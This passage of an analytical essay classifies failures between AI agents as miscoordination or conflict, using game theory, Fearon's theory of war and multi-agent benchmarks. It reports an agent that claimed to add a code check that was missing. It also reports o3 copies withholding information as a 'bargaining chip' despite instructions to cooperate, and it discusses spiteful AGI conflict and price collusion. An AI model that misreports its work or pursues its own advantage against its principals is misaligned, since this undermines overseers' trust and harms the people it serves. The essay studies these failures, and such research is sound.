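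Players who want only to come out ahead are in a zero-sum game, so there is no joint gain for them to miss. Players who want only equality find mutual defection as good as mutual cooperation. Pure altruists' interests still conflict, because each wants to be the one who makes the sacrifice.

Altruists have the same trouble in Bach or Stravinsky. If each player puts a weight of *w* on the other's payoff, meeting at their own favourite concert is worth 3 + 2*w* and meeting at the other's favourite is worth 2 + 3*w*, a difference of 1 − *w*. At *w* = 1 the difference is zero and the game becomes Pure Coordination. Above 1, each prefers the other's favourite, and they can end up at different concerts just as selfish players can.

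An experiment by Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad, cited by Colman and colleagues, provides evidence of these changes in preferences. Subjects played a single Prisoner's Dilemma after learning that the other player had already defected. Among those whom the experimenters had led to feel empathy for the other player, 45% cooperated, compared with none in the control group.

Spite can turn a common interest into a conflict. Suppose the row player in Pure Coordination subtracts twice the column player's payoff from their own. A match is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the row player, who prefers a mismatch. If the column player is selfish, matches are worth (−1, 1) and mismatches (0, 0), so their interests are completely opposed. Milder spite doesn't have this effect, since a player who subtracts only half the other's payoff still values a match at 0.5. If both players subtract twice the other's payoff,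 they have a common interest again, because both prefer a mismatch.

### The reply that payoffs already are preferences

Many economists would object that a true altruist was never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Payoffs in game theory represent preferences by definition, so a table of dollars or prison years doesn't describe the game an altruist is playing. Colman and colleagues accept this point. In their example, a jazz lover and a classical music lover each buy a recording that the other will like. Both are still maximising their own utility, because their preferences are altruistic.

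The objection is correct as a matter of definition, but someone still has to find out what the right payoffs are. According to the revealed-preference view, a player's choices show its payoffs. But players choose only their own actions, and the outcome also depends on what the other players do. A hunter who goes after a hare may prefer hare to stag, or may prefer stag but expect the other hunter to desert.

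The stricter view that preferences are nothing more than choices also rules out mistakes, so two agents with the same goal could never fail to achieve it through a bad decision. Weibull's comparison with chess shows why this is implausible. No human knows the best move in every position, so a losing move is poor evidence that the player wanted to lose. Better evidence would come from separate choices in which the agent picks an outcome directly, with no other player to predict.

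Sen also separated choices from preferences. He suggested that people might act as if they had moral preferences while their welfare still followed the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that all would be better off if everyone did this. Macintosh objects that someone who ranks outcomes one way and actions another has inconsistent preferences. If Sen is right, though, a label based on the agents' welfare can differ from one based on the preferences they act on.

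### Identical and symmetric objectives

*Multi-Agent Risks* uses a strict version of the preference criterion for miscoordination. The agents must have identical objectives, not just symmetric ones, so the two rivals for a single prize don't qualify.

The difference is easy to miss with AI agents, because the same words can give two agents different goals. Suppose both people in the lunch example tell their agents, "Book a place near my office." Their offices are in different buildings, so one agent prefers the café and the other prefers the noodle bar. If both people instead say, "Make sure we have lunch together on Thursday, I don't mind where," the agents have the same goal. The lunch might not happen in either case, but the failure would be miscoordination only in the second.

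People rarely have identical objectives in this sense. *Multi-Agent Risks* gives the example of two teammates who both want to win but may each want to score the winning point. AI agents can more easily have identical objectives, especially when a single principal deploys several of them on one task.

The survey also allows objectives that are only approximately identical. Two self-driving cars might each gain a little from risky overtaking, but both would lose far more in a collision. The survey doesn't specify how small the difference in objectives must be. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.99, their valuations of either outcome where only one defects differ by just 0.03, while mutual defection leaves each 1.99 worse off than mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is still conflict under the strict test, but miscoordination under the approximate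 one. A formal measure of how far preferences agree would avoid the need for a sharp cutoff.

### What counts as an AI agent's objective

To apply the preference criterion to AI agents, an observer first has to decide what their objective is. There are at least three candidates.

The simplest way to define what an agent wants is by its instruction. The instruction states what the principal asked for, and anyone with access to the prompt can check it. But the agent may not follow it, or may follow it only when nothing else interferes.

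Another candidate is a goal learned in training. Training a model to score well on many tasks can leave tendencies that persist whatever the prompt contains. For example, a model trained mainly on negotiations might keep bargaining after being told to share. Such a goal is not written down, so researchers have to infer it, mostly from what the model does in many situations.

The last candidate is the goal that best explains the agent's behaviour in the interaction itself. A record of that behaviour is often available, which is an advantage, but the problem with the chess player applies here.

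Classifying by the agents' instructions can give a different label from classifying by their learned goals. Suppose both scheduling agents are instructed to arrange lunch anywhere, but training has taught each to hold out for the place most convenient for its user. The missed lunch is then miscoordination if we go by their instructions and conflict if we go by their learned goals.

### Coding agents with compatible tasks

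In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose tasks were compatible by design. The benchmark has 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and must each add a different feature. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes, and the agents succeed only if the merged code passes all the tests for both features.

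For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so the agents can always both succeed. But the features often require changes to the same parts of the code. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own separate solutions conflicted.

For comparison, a single agent had to add both features. Across five models, pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often on average than single agents. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent. These models date from 2025, so current systems may do better. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

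Letting agents exchange messages did not significantly affect their success, although they spent up to 20% of their steps on messaging. The messages did reduce clashing edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of the merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents that had agreed on who would edit which lines could still fail because they had not discussed what the code should do. In one case, they never agreed on which parameter values to use.

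Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures by hand and sorted them by cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.
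- **Communication (26%).** The agents did not exchange the information they needed. One asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer.

The researchers treat all three as gaps in ability. They also suggest that training plays a part, because models learn to distrust claims they cannot check. That distrust is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to trust what its partner says has changed.

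The preference criterion does not clearly label these failures as conflict or miscoordination. Each agent's goal is to get its own feature working in the merged code. If only one feature could work, each agent would prefer its own, so their objectives are compatible but not identical. Under the strict test, the failures would count as conflict, even though neither agent gains when the other's feature fails. If the objective is instead the benchmark's score, which requires both features to work, the agents have identical objectives and the failures are miscoordination. Miscoordination fits the researchers' own description better.

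### Why behaviour often fits two explanations

A forgetful agent that wanted both features to work could have broken its promise and left the check out, but so could a competent agent that cared only about its own feature. The merged code would look the same in both cases.

Behaviour depends on goals, beliefs and abilities together, so a change in one can make up for a change in another. For example, mutual defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once could come from two selfish players who chose correctly, or from two players who valued each other's payoff as much as their own but both chose badly.

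Observing repeated play does not necessarily reveal what the agents want. Two friendly players of Pure Coordination who each toss a coin choose different options half the time. If the spiteful player, who subtracts twice the other's payoff from their own, replaces one of them, the game has the same structure as Matching Pennies. In equilibrium both players then choose each option half the time, so they also choose different options half the time. An observer could not tell from the record of play which pair was playing, however long the record was.

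An observer can learn more by changing the situation. If the column player announces a choice in advance, a friendly partner will match it and a spiteful one will avoid it. But this test works only if the players can use the announcement. In CooperBench, messages did not raise the success rate, most likely because the agents used them badly. To tell inability from unwillingness, an experimenter needs to take over the difficult part of the task and see whether the agent then helps.

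### Experiments in which helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran such an experiment. Ten copies of the same model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces. Agents can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks. These actions are free and unlimited, and an agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

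The agents are told to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system. But an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sharing neither helps nor hurts the agent that shares. A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks, close to the 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 expected if every agent finishes two tasks every two rounds.

To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. A model that shares willingly should do well when software makes all the requests, and so should a model that can ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks when software answers all the requests. The researchers also tried two remedies on the original set-up. An explicit protocol told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit as soon as possible, and a bonus paid them $1,000 for each piece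 shared, compared with $10,000 for a finished task.

The table gives results as a percentage of the simple program's score and the remedies' effects as changes from each model's baseline.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Sharing automated | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | +2.4% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | +5.9% | −4.7% |
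| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | +64.4% | +20.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly at baseline, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared well when software made the requests but did poorly when it had to make them itself, so its main problem was ability. o3 almost matched the simple program when software did the sharing, so it was able to ask for information and submit tasks, but it failed when other agents depended on it to share.

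The models' written reasoning supports this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private notes, which the agents wrote each round before acting, for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and agents could gain nothing by trading information that they would not also gain by sharing it freely. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

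By the instruction, all ten copies of o3 had the same objective, so the preference criterion classifies their failure as miscoordination. By the goal that their bargaining suggests, each was pursuing its own advantage, and the failure was conflict. (Yadav and colleagues do not use these labels. They call it a failure of cooperation, as opposed to competence.)

The evidence is less clear for the other two models classified as unwilling. GPT-5-mini did poorly when requests were automated, but it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol changed no payoffs and only spelled out what to do, so GPT-5-mini may not have realised that the instruction required it to share. Even o3 improved by 82.6% with the protocol, so unwillingness may not fully explain its behaviour either. The bonus is also an imperfect test, because offering money for sharing signals to the agent that sharing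 matters.

The result for o3-mini is the hardest to explain as unwillingness. It reached 50.4% when it had to make its own requests but only 17.2% when software made them, and an unwilling model has no obvious reason to share less when requests are automated. Only 0.1% of its notes contained the phrases about withholding or leverage, even though they came from runs in which it completed just 27 tasks on average. With automated requests, it also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, down from 95.4%, and that part of the loss is unrelated to refusing to help. Messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3, so o3-mini may have lost track of its work under so many requests. If so, the test designed to measure willingness partly measured ability.

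## Classifying by the result

An observer often knows how an interaction ended without knowing what the agents wanted or which game they were playing. The outcome criterion compares the result with the other results the agents could have reached. Two texts from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI, define failure this way.

In the 2020 research agenda, Clifton uses "cooperation failures" for a broad class of inefficiencies in interactions between actors with transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did). The class includes destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Clifton does not divide it into miscoordination and conflict.

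*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives a more exact definition for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with very broad abilities. A "costly conflict" is an outcome that every agent involved ranks below some other outcome. This is slightly stricter than ordinary inefficiency, because every agent must prefer the alternative, not just one.

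A costly conflict need not involve fighting. The crash in Chicken is one, but so are mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the missed lunch. Clifton concedes in a footnote that the definition does not pick out especially bad conflicts, so a small waste falls into the same category as a catastrophic war.

### What a bad result reveals

Suppose an observer learns only that two players got 0 each and that both could have done better. The players may have chosen different options in Pure Coordination or gone to different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky, since each player gets 0 for a mismatch in either game.

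An observer can show that something failed by identifying just one better outcome, such as 1, 1 in the first game or 3, 2 in the second. The observer must compare the better outcomes with each other to tell the two failures apart. Players in Pure Coordination are indifferent between them, while those in Bach or Stravinsky disagree about which is best. An observer who makes this comparison is already using the structure or preference criterion.

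Experimental results can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. *Multi-Agent Risks* describes GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, and lose it if they take too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested in 2024 sustained the resource only 54% of the time. A collapse leaves all the agents worse off than restraint would have. It could result from greed, or from agents that all aimed to preserve the fish but misjudged how many they could catch.

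None of the frameworks covered so far uses outcomes alone to separate miscoordination from conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks* separates them by the agents' objectives and uses a shortfall in the outcome only to establish that the agents failed. Clifton's 2022 post treats miscoordination as one cause of costly conflict, so the two are not mutually exclusive. Stastny and colleagues sort games by their efficient equilibria. The benchmark by Cobben and colleagues uses the total payoff to determine whether the models failed and the game to classify the failure.

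The outcome criterion is therefore a way of detecting failures, and even for this purpose it has several problems.

### Threats that succeed

Clifton's 2020 agenda includes a small model of coercion. A threatener demands resources from a target, who can give in or refuse. If there is no threat, both get 0. If the target gives in to a threat, the target gets −5 and the threatener gets 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target gets −10 and the threatener gets −2.

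In the threat game, a successful threat is efficient because every other outcome is worse for the threatener. The only inefficient outcome is the one in which the threatener carries out the threat. In Chicken, the outcome is also efficient when one driver frightens the other into swerving. Yet Clifton lists coercion in general among the inefficiencies.

Clifton answers that carrying out a threat also harms the threatener, as going to war does, and may lead to retaliation or legal action. This answer applies only to threats that fail, but a threatener can rarely be sure of success. If the target gives in half the time, the threatener expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.5, and the target expects −7.5. Both would do better if the target gave in two times out of five and the threatener made no threat the other three times, which would give them 2 and −2 on average. A risky threat is therefore inefficient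 when judged in advance, even if it works. The threatener still expects to gain from it if the target gives in more than two times in seven.

However, a threat that is certain to work is still efficient. Clifton's proposed remedy, a "surrogate goal", has a similar limit, because it removes most of the waste but leaves the transfer in place. The target adopts a goal that it does not truly value, so that threateners will aim at this goal rather than something that matters. In Clifton's example, a target that refuses such a threat loses nothing instead of 10, but one that gives in still loses 5.

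The two versions of the outcome criterion also disagree about a refused threat against a surrogate goal. The target gets 0 and the threatener gets −1.9. This outcome is inefficient, because without the threat the threatener would have done better and the target no worse. But it is not a costly conflict, because the target has no reason to prefer the alternative.

### Judging before or after the event

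Clifton's 2022 definition applies to the actual outcome ("ex post"), so bad luck can count as failure. Suppose two agents each invest 1 in a joint project that has a 50% chance of paying each of them 3 and otherwise pays nothing. Each expects to gain 0.5. If the project fails, each loses 1 and would rather have kept it. Under the definition, this is a costly conflict, even though the agents agreed on everything and chose sensibly.

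Classifying by the result can also miss a coordination failure when the players are lucky. If both players of Bach or Stravinsky randomise as in the game's third equilibrium, they still choose the same concert 48% of the time, and each of those outcomes is efficient.

An obvious solution is to judge the agents' strategies by their expected payoffs, as Stastny and colleagues do. Attempting the joint project then counts as efficient if the agents had no better option, even if the project fails. Randomising in Bach or Stravinsky is inefficient, even when the players happen to meet.

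But expected payoffs depend on probabilities, and the agents may disagree about them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states that can either divide $100 or go to war over it. War costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. It is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. War is also inefficient in hindsight, because the winner ends up with $80 and the loser with −$20, and both would have been better off with a split of $90 and $10.

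If each state is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 gives both that much. By their own estimates, war is efficient beforehand, although at least one must be wrong. In Fearon's view, fully rational states with the same information would not disagree like this, so the disagreement must come from private information or from a limit on their rationality.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for choices that rest on conflicting beliefs. One option counts as an improvement on another only if everyone affected prefers it under their own beliefs and there is some single belief under which they would all prefer it. By this test, war in Fearon's example is not an improvement on an even split, because a state prefers war to $50 only if its chance of winning is above 70%, and no single belief can give both states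 a chance that high.

A start-up described by Gilboa and colleagues passes the test. The founder thinks it has a 90% chance of success and the investor thinks 30%, but the investor is willing to put up $1 million in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. The deal would make sense to both at any shared probability of success above one in six. If the start-up fails, that is bad luck rather than a failure to cooperate.

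Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had already argued in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that society need not endorse a unanimous choice based on contradictory beliefs. Their example is a duel that both gentlemen want to fight because each is confident of winning.

Rejecting war as an improvement does not show that it is inefficient, since the overconfident states still prefer it to an even split. For a stronger argument, suppose both states believed that the first would win with probability *p*. If they gave the first state 100*p* dollars and the second the rest, each would get $20 more than it could expect from war. Some split is therefore better for both under any belief they could share, although they would have to agree on the odds to know which one.

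### Agents with nothing better than the fight

According to Fearon, war is always inefficient after the fact unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, "as a consumption good". Clifton's 2022 post describes two kinds of agent to which a similar exception could apply. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its goal were to minimise another agent's payoff. An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept any settlement except its favourite. With such agents there may be no outcome that everyone prefers to the fight, so even a ruinous war would not count as a costly conflict.

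Clifton considers these pure cases unlikely and treats them as the extremes of a range of "conflict-prone preferences". With milder versions, better outcomes still exist, but there are fewer of them. In Fearon's example, suppose each state values its own money minus *s* times the other's. An even split is then worth 50(1 − *s*) to each state, and war is worth 30(1 − *s*).

- Without spite (*s* = 0), each state accepts anything above $30, so the acceptable splits cover a range of $40.
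- At *s* = 0.5, each state wants at least $43.33, and the range shrinks to about $13.
- At *s* = 1, only the even split is as good as war for both.
- Above 1, no split is acceptable to both.

If only one state is spiteful, the two can still find a split that both prefer to war, however large *s* is. They can fail to find one only if the spiteful state doesn't care about its own money at all.

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists three preferences that could make AI systems more prone to conflict: spite, vengefulness (spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged it) and a taste for risk. A taste for risk does not necessarily rule out an outcome that is better for both sides than war. A risk-seeking state may prefer war to a guaranteed share worth more than war's average payoff, but tossing a coin for the whole $100 offers the same odds without the $20 cost of war.

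Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a similar idea, in which two countries that both want a territory run a war simulator they both trust. They give the territory to the simulated winner and avoid the losses of a real war. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Without such a lottery, even agents with no taste for fighting may have no better option than to fight. Suppose two factions want a holy site that they cannot divide, and neither can compensate the other for losing it. If each would rather fight than surrender the site, no available outcome is better for both. Clifton writes in a footnote to a 2022 post that such a war is not inefficient for the factions, but the post's appendix lists indivisible stakes, when the agents cannot randomise, among the causes of inefficient outcomes. The two statements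 are consistent only if the footnote compares the war with what the factions can actually do and the appendix compares it with what they could do with a lottery. Anyone applying the outcome criterion must also decide which alternatives to count.

### Whose losses count

A war between two spiteful AI systems might suit both of them but be disastrous for everyone else. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the introduction to Clifton's 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk series, therefore distinguishes conflict that is bad by human values ("by our lights") from conflict that is bad by the AGIs' own values.

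The series normally uses "conflict" on its own to mean conflict that is costly by human values, but it defines "costly conflict" as inefficiency relative to the AGIs' preferences. The two will often coincide, because a war that destroys resources usually harms the AGIs' plans as well as ours, but this is not guaranteed.

The scheduling agents could be a small example. Suppose training has made both so unforgiving that each would rather have no lunch than accept the other's restaurant. No available outcome is then better for both than the missed lunch by the agents' own values, although either restaurant would have been better by their principals' values.

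If two shops' pricing agents try to fix prices and fail, they miss a joint gain, but the shops' customers benefit. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks* has a separate category, collusion, for unwanted cooperation between AI systems.

Human values are no simpler to apply when the humans disagree. The introduction to the 2022 series addresses part of this problem by focusing on "unendorsed conflict", which results from decisions that none of the AGIs' human principals would endorse after suitable reflection. This excludes wars that people knowingly order, since better AI design would not change those people's motives. The introduction describes the definition as vague. The definition also depends on more than the result. Two wars could do identical damage, but only one of them might be unendorsed, because a principal in the other would approve of it even on reflection.

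### Total welfare instead of the Pareto test

Asking only whether a result is efficient (the Pareto test) avoids weighing one person's gains against another's. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies AI agents that act for human principals, and it does weigh those gains, measuring the result by the average of the principals' payoffs. The principals' welfare regret is the highest average payoff they could have had minus the average they can expect from what the agents do.

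An efficient outcome can still count as a failure when results are judged by welfare regret. Stastny and colleagues describe a very lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players get (15, 10) at one concert and (1, 11) at the other. Both outcomes are efficient because each player prefers a different concert. But the average payoff is 12.5 at the first concert and 6 at the second, so choosing the second means a welfare regret of 6.5.

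The table applies both tests to results from several games, treating the players as the principals. The regret figures follow from the definition used by Sourbut and colleagues, who do not discuss these games.

| Result | Payoffs | Efficient? | Welfare regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky: different concerts | 0, 0 | No | 2.5 |
| Chicken: one driver swerves | −1, 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one player defects | −3, 0 | Yes | 0.5 |
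| Threat game: the target gives in | −5, 5 | Yes | 0 |
| Threat game: the threatener carries out the threat | −10, −2 | No | 6 |
| Lopsided Bach or Stravinsky: second concert | 1, 11 | Yes | 6.5 |

Total welfare does not solve the problem of successful threats, because when the target gives in, 5 units move from one party to the other and the average stays the same. Regret would be positive only if the target lost more than the threatener gained. A rule based on the worse-off party's payoff would count this outcome as a failure, since that party gets −5 instead of 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the average does show a loss when one player exploits the other, even though that outcome is Pareto-efficient.

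Like the utilitarian sum, the average depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying the second player's payoffs by 20 in the lopsided game makes the outcomes (15, 200) and (1, 220), so the second concert has the higher average and the failure disappears.

This matters when AI agents act for people, because an agent can have the same preferences as its principal on a different scale. Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents who share their principals' preferences exactly, and can pursue them perfectly both alone and together, will reach an efficient outcome for the principals. That outcome may not have the highest average payoff. Suppose the principals have the original payoffs, but the second agent has its principal's payoffs multiplied by 20. The agents maximise their own average by choosing the second concert, which gives the principals an average of 6 instead of 12.5. This is a large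 failure under the welfare test but not a failure under the Pareto test, even though neither agent was disloyal or made a mistake.

In a common-interest game, an efficient outcome is the best one for every player, so it also has the highest average payoff. An efficient result with positive welfare regret can therefore occur only when the players' interests clash. When a result fits this pattern, the two tests together can rule out miscoordination between agents with identical interests, but measuring welfare regret requires knowing the payoffs of outcomes that did not occur.

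## Miscoordination as one cause of conflict

Under Clifton's 2022 definition, a crash in Chicken is a costly conflict whatever led up to it, because both drivers would have preferred another outcome. Clifton gives miscoordination as one reason rational agents end up in such outcomes, so the same crash can be both a conflict and a case of miscoordination. The cause criterion classifies failures by why the agents missed a better result.

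### Fearon's explanations of war

Clifton's list of causes builds on Fearon's 1995 article about war. Because war is costly, two states can nearly always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. For example, if they can divide $100 peacefully or fight over it at a cost of $20 each, settling leaves them $40 more to share. Fearon therefore requires an explanation of war to show what kept the states from settling, as well as why they wanted to fight. He accepts three such explanations.

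One cause of war is private information that a state has reason to misrepresent. Suppose states A and B are in a dispute over $100, and each has an even chance of winning it all in a war. A can make B a single offer. War would cost A $20, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B $20 or only $5. B will accept $30 if its cost is $20, but will accept no less than $45 if its cost is $5. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B's cost is $20, offering $30 is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = $60 to A on average, while offering $45 leaves A with $55 for sure. A therefore offers $30 and accepts a 25% risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that war would cost it only $5, because A knows B would say the same if the cost were $20.

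Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Before the war, many Russians underestimated Japan's forces. Japan's leaders could not correct this by announcing how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Another explanation is that states cannot commit to a settlement. Suppose that whoever strikes first has an 80% chance of winning the $100. Striking first is worth $60 to either state, and no split gives both $60. Both would still prefer an even split to attacking at the same moment, which is worth $30 to each, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. Repetition can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not help here if the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate.

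A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year, and both discount the future so that owning it forever is worth 10. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1.

- If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.
- If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. From next year the rising state can demand 80% of the yield without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state 0.2 a year. The total is worth 2.8.

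The declining state therefore attacks. A permanent split giving it 65% of the yield would be worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the rising state, which expects only 2 from a war now. But the rising state cannot commit to not asking for more later.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that the stakes may be indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and two princes could not easily share it. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, since states can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another issue or draw lots. Clifton adds that drawing lots also requires commitment, because the loser may decide to fight anyway.

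Fearon's list does not include miscoordination. He considers a version of the Stag Hunt in which neither state wants to attack unless it expects the other to, and thinks the two states could easily solve it by talking. Schelling had worried that mutual fear of a surprise attack could start a war in such a case. Later research mostly followed Fearon. The political scientist Robert Powell describes this research as emphasising information problems and commitment problems as sources of inefficiency.

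### Six causes

Fearon assumes that states will reach an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected utility given its beliefs. Two such agents can have mistaken beliefs about each other's plans, so they may fail to reach an equilibrium that would have suited both.

The 2022 post arranges the causes in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible sources. It divides them mainly by whether they can operate in equilibrium, that is, when the agents know each other's strategies (apart from any private information) and respond to them as well as they can.

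| Cause of the inefficient outcome | Can operate in equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents cannot or will not disclose | Yes | A state gambles that its rival will give up without much of a fight |
| Inability to commit | Yes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | Yes | A holy site claimed by two factions |
| Settling on an inefficient equilibrium | Yes | Both players hunt hares in the Stag Hunt |
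| Miscoordination | No | Both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | No | A program that always defects, chosen as a precaution |

Settling on an inefficient equilibrium resembles miscoordination but is listed as a separate cause. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two hunters who each expect the other to hunt a hare will both hunt hares, and both will have predicted correctly. Clifton considers this cause unlikely and leaves it out of the main discussion, but Cobben and colleagues count poor results in the Stag Hunt as coordination failures.

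Miscoordination from fear of punishment requires a more unusual game. Suppose the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma submit computer programs that can read each other's code, and that the programs have a third action, "punish", which leaves its victim with −5. FairBot cooperates with programs that will cooperate with it, and DefectBot always defects. A player may suspect that the other program punishes FairBot but merely defects against DefectBot. If the chance of this is *q*, and the other program otherwise cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot expects −1 − 4*q* and DefectBot gets −2, so DefectBot is better when *q* is above one quarter. Two players who both put *q* above one quarter would submit DefectBot and get −2 each, even if neither intended to punish. Clifton calls the situation implausible but possible.

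### Is the list complete?

Clifton argues informally that only these six causes can produce conflict between rational agents. If the agents are in equilibrium but the outcome is inefficient, either the game has an efficient equilibrium that they are not playing, or it has none.

If it has none and there is no private information, the agents must be unable either to make conditional commitments or to randomise together. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that agents that can do both can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. If there is private information, agents can still reach an efficient equilibrium provided they can also disclose it conditionally. For example, a state might reveal its military strength only to a rival that has committed not to exploit what it learns. If they don't reach one, they must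 be unable to make such disclosures.

Now suppose the agents are not in equilibrium. If each agent's strategy belongs to an efficient equilibrium, but not the same one, the agents have miscoordinated. Otherwise, at least one agent's strategy does not belong to any efficient equilibrium. Clifton argues that an agent able to make conditional commitments would choose such a strategy only if it feared punishment for cooperating.

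The Stag Hunt shows a gap in this last step. Suppose one hunter waits for the stag while the other, who doubts the first, goes after a hare. The game has an efficient equilibrium, but the hunters are not in any equilibrium. This is not miscoordination as the fault tree defines it, because hunting hares is not part of the efficient equilibrium. Fear of punishment is not the cause either. Clifton could reply that the doubtful hunter would have hunted the stag if the two could have made conditional commitments, so the cause is an inability to commit. That reply keeps the list complete, but it attributes the failure to a missing commitment in a game that has a good equilibrium without one. It seems simpler to count as miscoordination any failure that results from wrongly predicting the other agent, which would also cover the fear of punishment.

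Other lists of causes are less of a challenge. The lecture *The Causes of War* adds "costs of peace" to private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. If staying armed against a rival is expensive enough, fighting once may be cheaper. But the states would not need the weapons if both could commit to disarm, so this is arguably a commitment problem.

A more serious limitation is the premise that agents maximise expected utility. An agent can forget a promise or misread a message, like the coding agent that reported adding a check that was missing from the merged code. None of the six causes covers such mistakes, and Fearon deliberately excludes them too, because he wants to explain how rational states could end up at war.

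Current AI agents may not fit the premise well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities as they learn) in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models were more conservative. This makes it risky to assume that every failure between such models has one of the six causes, although the models may still have been maximising something, since a cautious maximiser might also make modest offers.

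### One crash, three causes

In Chicken, different causes can produce the same event. Suppose a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *q*. With the payoffs used earlier, swerving is worth −(1 − *q*) and driving on is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*), so driving on is better when *q* is above 0.9.

In Clifton's example of miscoordination, each driver is 95% sure that the other will swerve. Each therefore expects a payoff of 0.45 from driving on and −0.05 from swerving, so both drive on and crash. Both made the best choice given what they believed, but their beliefs were wrong.

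In the randomising equilibrium, where drivers crash 1% of the time, each correctly believes that the other will swerve with probability 0.9, and is therefore indifferent between swerving and driving on. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, although they could get 0 each by both swerving, or 0 on average by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. By the definitions in the fault tree, they have settled on an inefficient equilibrium. Little explains a particular crash beyond the fact that both drivers happened to drive on. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a similar point about war, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. On this view, when those conditions are met, whether a particular war breaks out is a matter of chance.

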